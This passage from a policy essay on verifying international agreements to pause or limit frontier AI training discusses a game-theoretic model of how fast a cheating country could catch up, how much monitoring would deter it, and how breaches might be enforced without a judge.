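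The same arithmetic is a reason to worry about Protective Actions, because the draft does not define "credible evidence". Missing a deadline would not prove bad faith either. Scher and colleagues give parties 120 days to register every cluster of more than 16 H100s, but their own timetable for finding chips allows about two years for the smallest clusters, so an honest government could easily be in breach once the 120 days are over.

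### Why the response cannot take too long

Extra checks give a cheating country more time to make progress. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause frontier AI development for 36 months, when one is six months behind the other. If the follower secretly continued development from the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to close the six-month gap, because about 81% of its initial progress comes from the leader's advances, which contribute less as the gap closes.

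Both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, and Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months. A secret project that starts later therefore moves faster. After one year of the pause, the follower could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years, in 5.7 months, although the visible gap between the countries has not changed. The leader has only that long to detect the project and respond.

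Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter the follower. If monitoring produces *m* findings a month on average against a cheat, and the leader has *w* months to respond, the chance of catching the cheat in time is:

1 − e<sup>−*mw*</sup>

In the baseline, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from cooperating, 3.2 from cheating successfully and 1.0 from an open race. A country caught cheating ends up in the race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught reaches about 32%, because 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 is about 2.5. Reaching that chance takes only about 0.032 findings a month if there are 12 months to respond, and about 0.067 if there are 5.7.

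Each country loses 27 units for every unit of *m* and gains only 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing. It will therefore accept at most 0.056 findings a month (1.5 ÷ 27), which is enough to deter cheating only while the leader has at least 6.9 months to respond. In the baseline, the leader's response time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9 of the pause.

| Change to the baseline | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
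|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cooperation cannot start |
| The response takes one month after a finding | 14.8 |
| The response takes two months after a finding | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |

These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration and fixed the follower's time to respond to a cheating leader at 12 months. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. Even when cooperation can hold, an open race is also possible. The most important assumption for a suspected breach is that every finding is public and true. If most alerts are false, some of the monitoring budget goes on investigating honest operators, so cooperation would probably fail earlier. The result that the time to respond shrinks as computing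 power grows is more robust than the dates.

Two countries of similar strength would have less time. A follower six months behind the leader, but with as much computing power, could catch up in 4.4 months. Cooperation could not start at the baseline monitoring cost, but it could at half that cost.

The illustrative agreement does not pause anything, so the model applies to it only loosely. Still, the model suggests which deadlines would become dangerous if negotiators later added limits on training. A secret run that began on the first day of a quarter would not appear in a report until day 105, and the 30-day procedure would delay a response until day 135, or about 4.4 months. That is tolerable if a cheat needs 12 months to catch up, barely fast enough if it needs 5.7 months, and too slow against a follower with equal computing power. Monthly reports would cut the total to about 75 days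 without removing any checks.

The yearly review would be the time to make that change. The participants should also reconsider the reporting level then, because the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, according to an estimate Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, a 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP run next year could match one that takes 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> today.

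### Can anyone enforce rules that nobody may judge?

The main objection to such an agreement is that its rules mean nothing without a judge. Beijing can call the refusal of the logs a breach, and Washington can say the same of the withheld report. Each government will claim that it complied, and nobody can say which of them is right.

Even without a court, a government may comply because it expects to lose something if it doesn't. Washington wants to see Chinese chip figures, and it will lose access to some of them if it ignores Beijing's questions. In Gan's model, which also has no court, the prospect that the other country will resume its own development deters cheating. A court might not help much against the strongest countries anyway. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China can veto findings against themselves, so each would ultimately have to rely on its own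 response to a breach by the other.

This reply is convincing for an exchange of information, where cheating gains a government fairly little and the exchange is worth keeping. It fails when the gain is large. In the example, the procedure catches about half of all violations, and withholding reports does not take away the gain, so the reports would have to be worth more than twice as much as the gain to deter cheating. A government that thinks a secret training run will give it a lasting military advantage will not value any collection of chip figures that highly.

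Reciprocity also fails if a country would hurt itself too much by carrying out its threat. Gan tests a case in which an open race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. At the start of the pause, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart the race, so its threat to restart doesn't deter the follower. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months, when safety research has made a race less dangerous, and cooperation can then hold only until month 10.4. Withholding a report is a much more credible threat because it risks so little, but it also deters less for the same reason.

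Some violations never lead to a response. For example, an undeclared site files no reports, so there is no gap in them for anyone to notice. A government with good intelligence on its rival may not care about losing the rival's reports, and one that plans to leave the agreement next month will care even less. An American company that hid a training run from the US government would lose little if China stopped sending figures to the United States, so the US government would need a domestic way to punish it.

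An agreement to halt large training runs would therefore need a stronger deterrent than the loss of reports. Scher and colleagues would ultimately allow force, and Belfield would cut off chip imports. Either penalty could do great damage if the suspicion were wrong, so governments would have much more reason to settle in advance who decides whether a breach has occurred.
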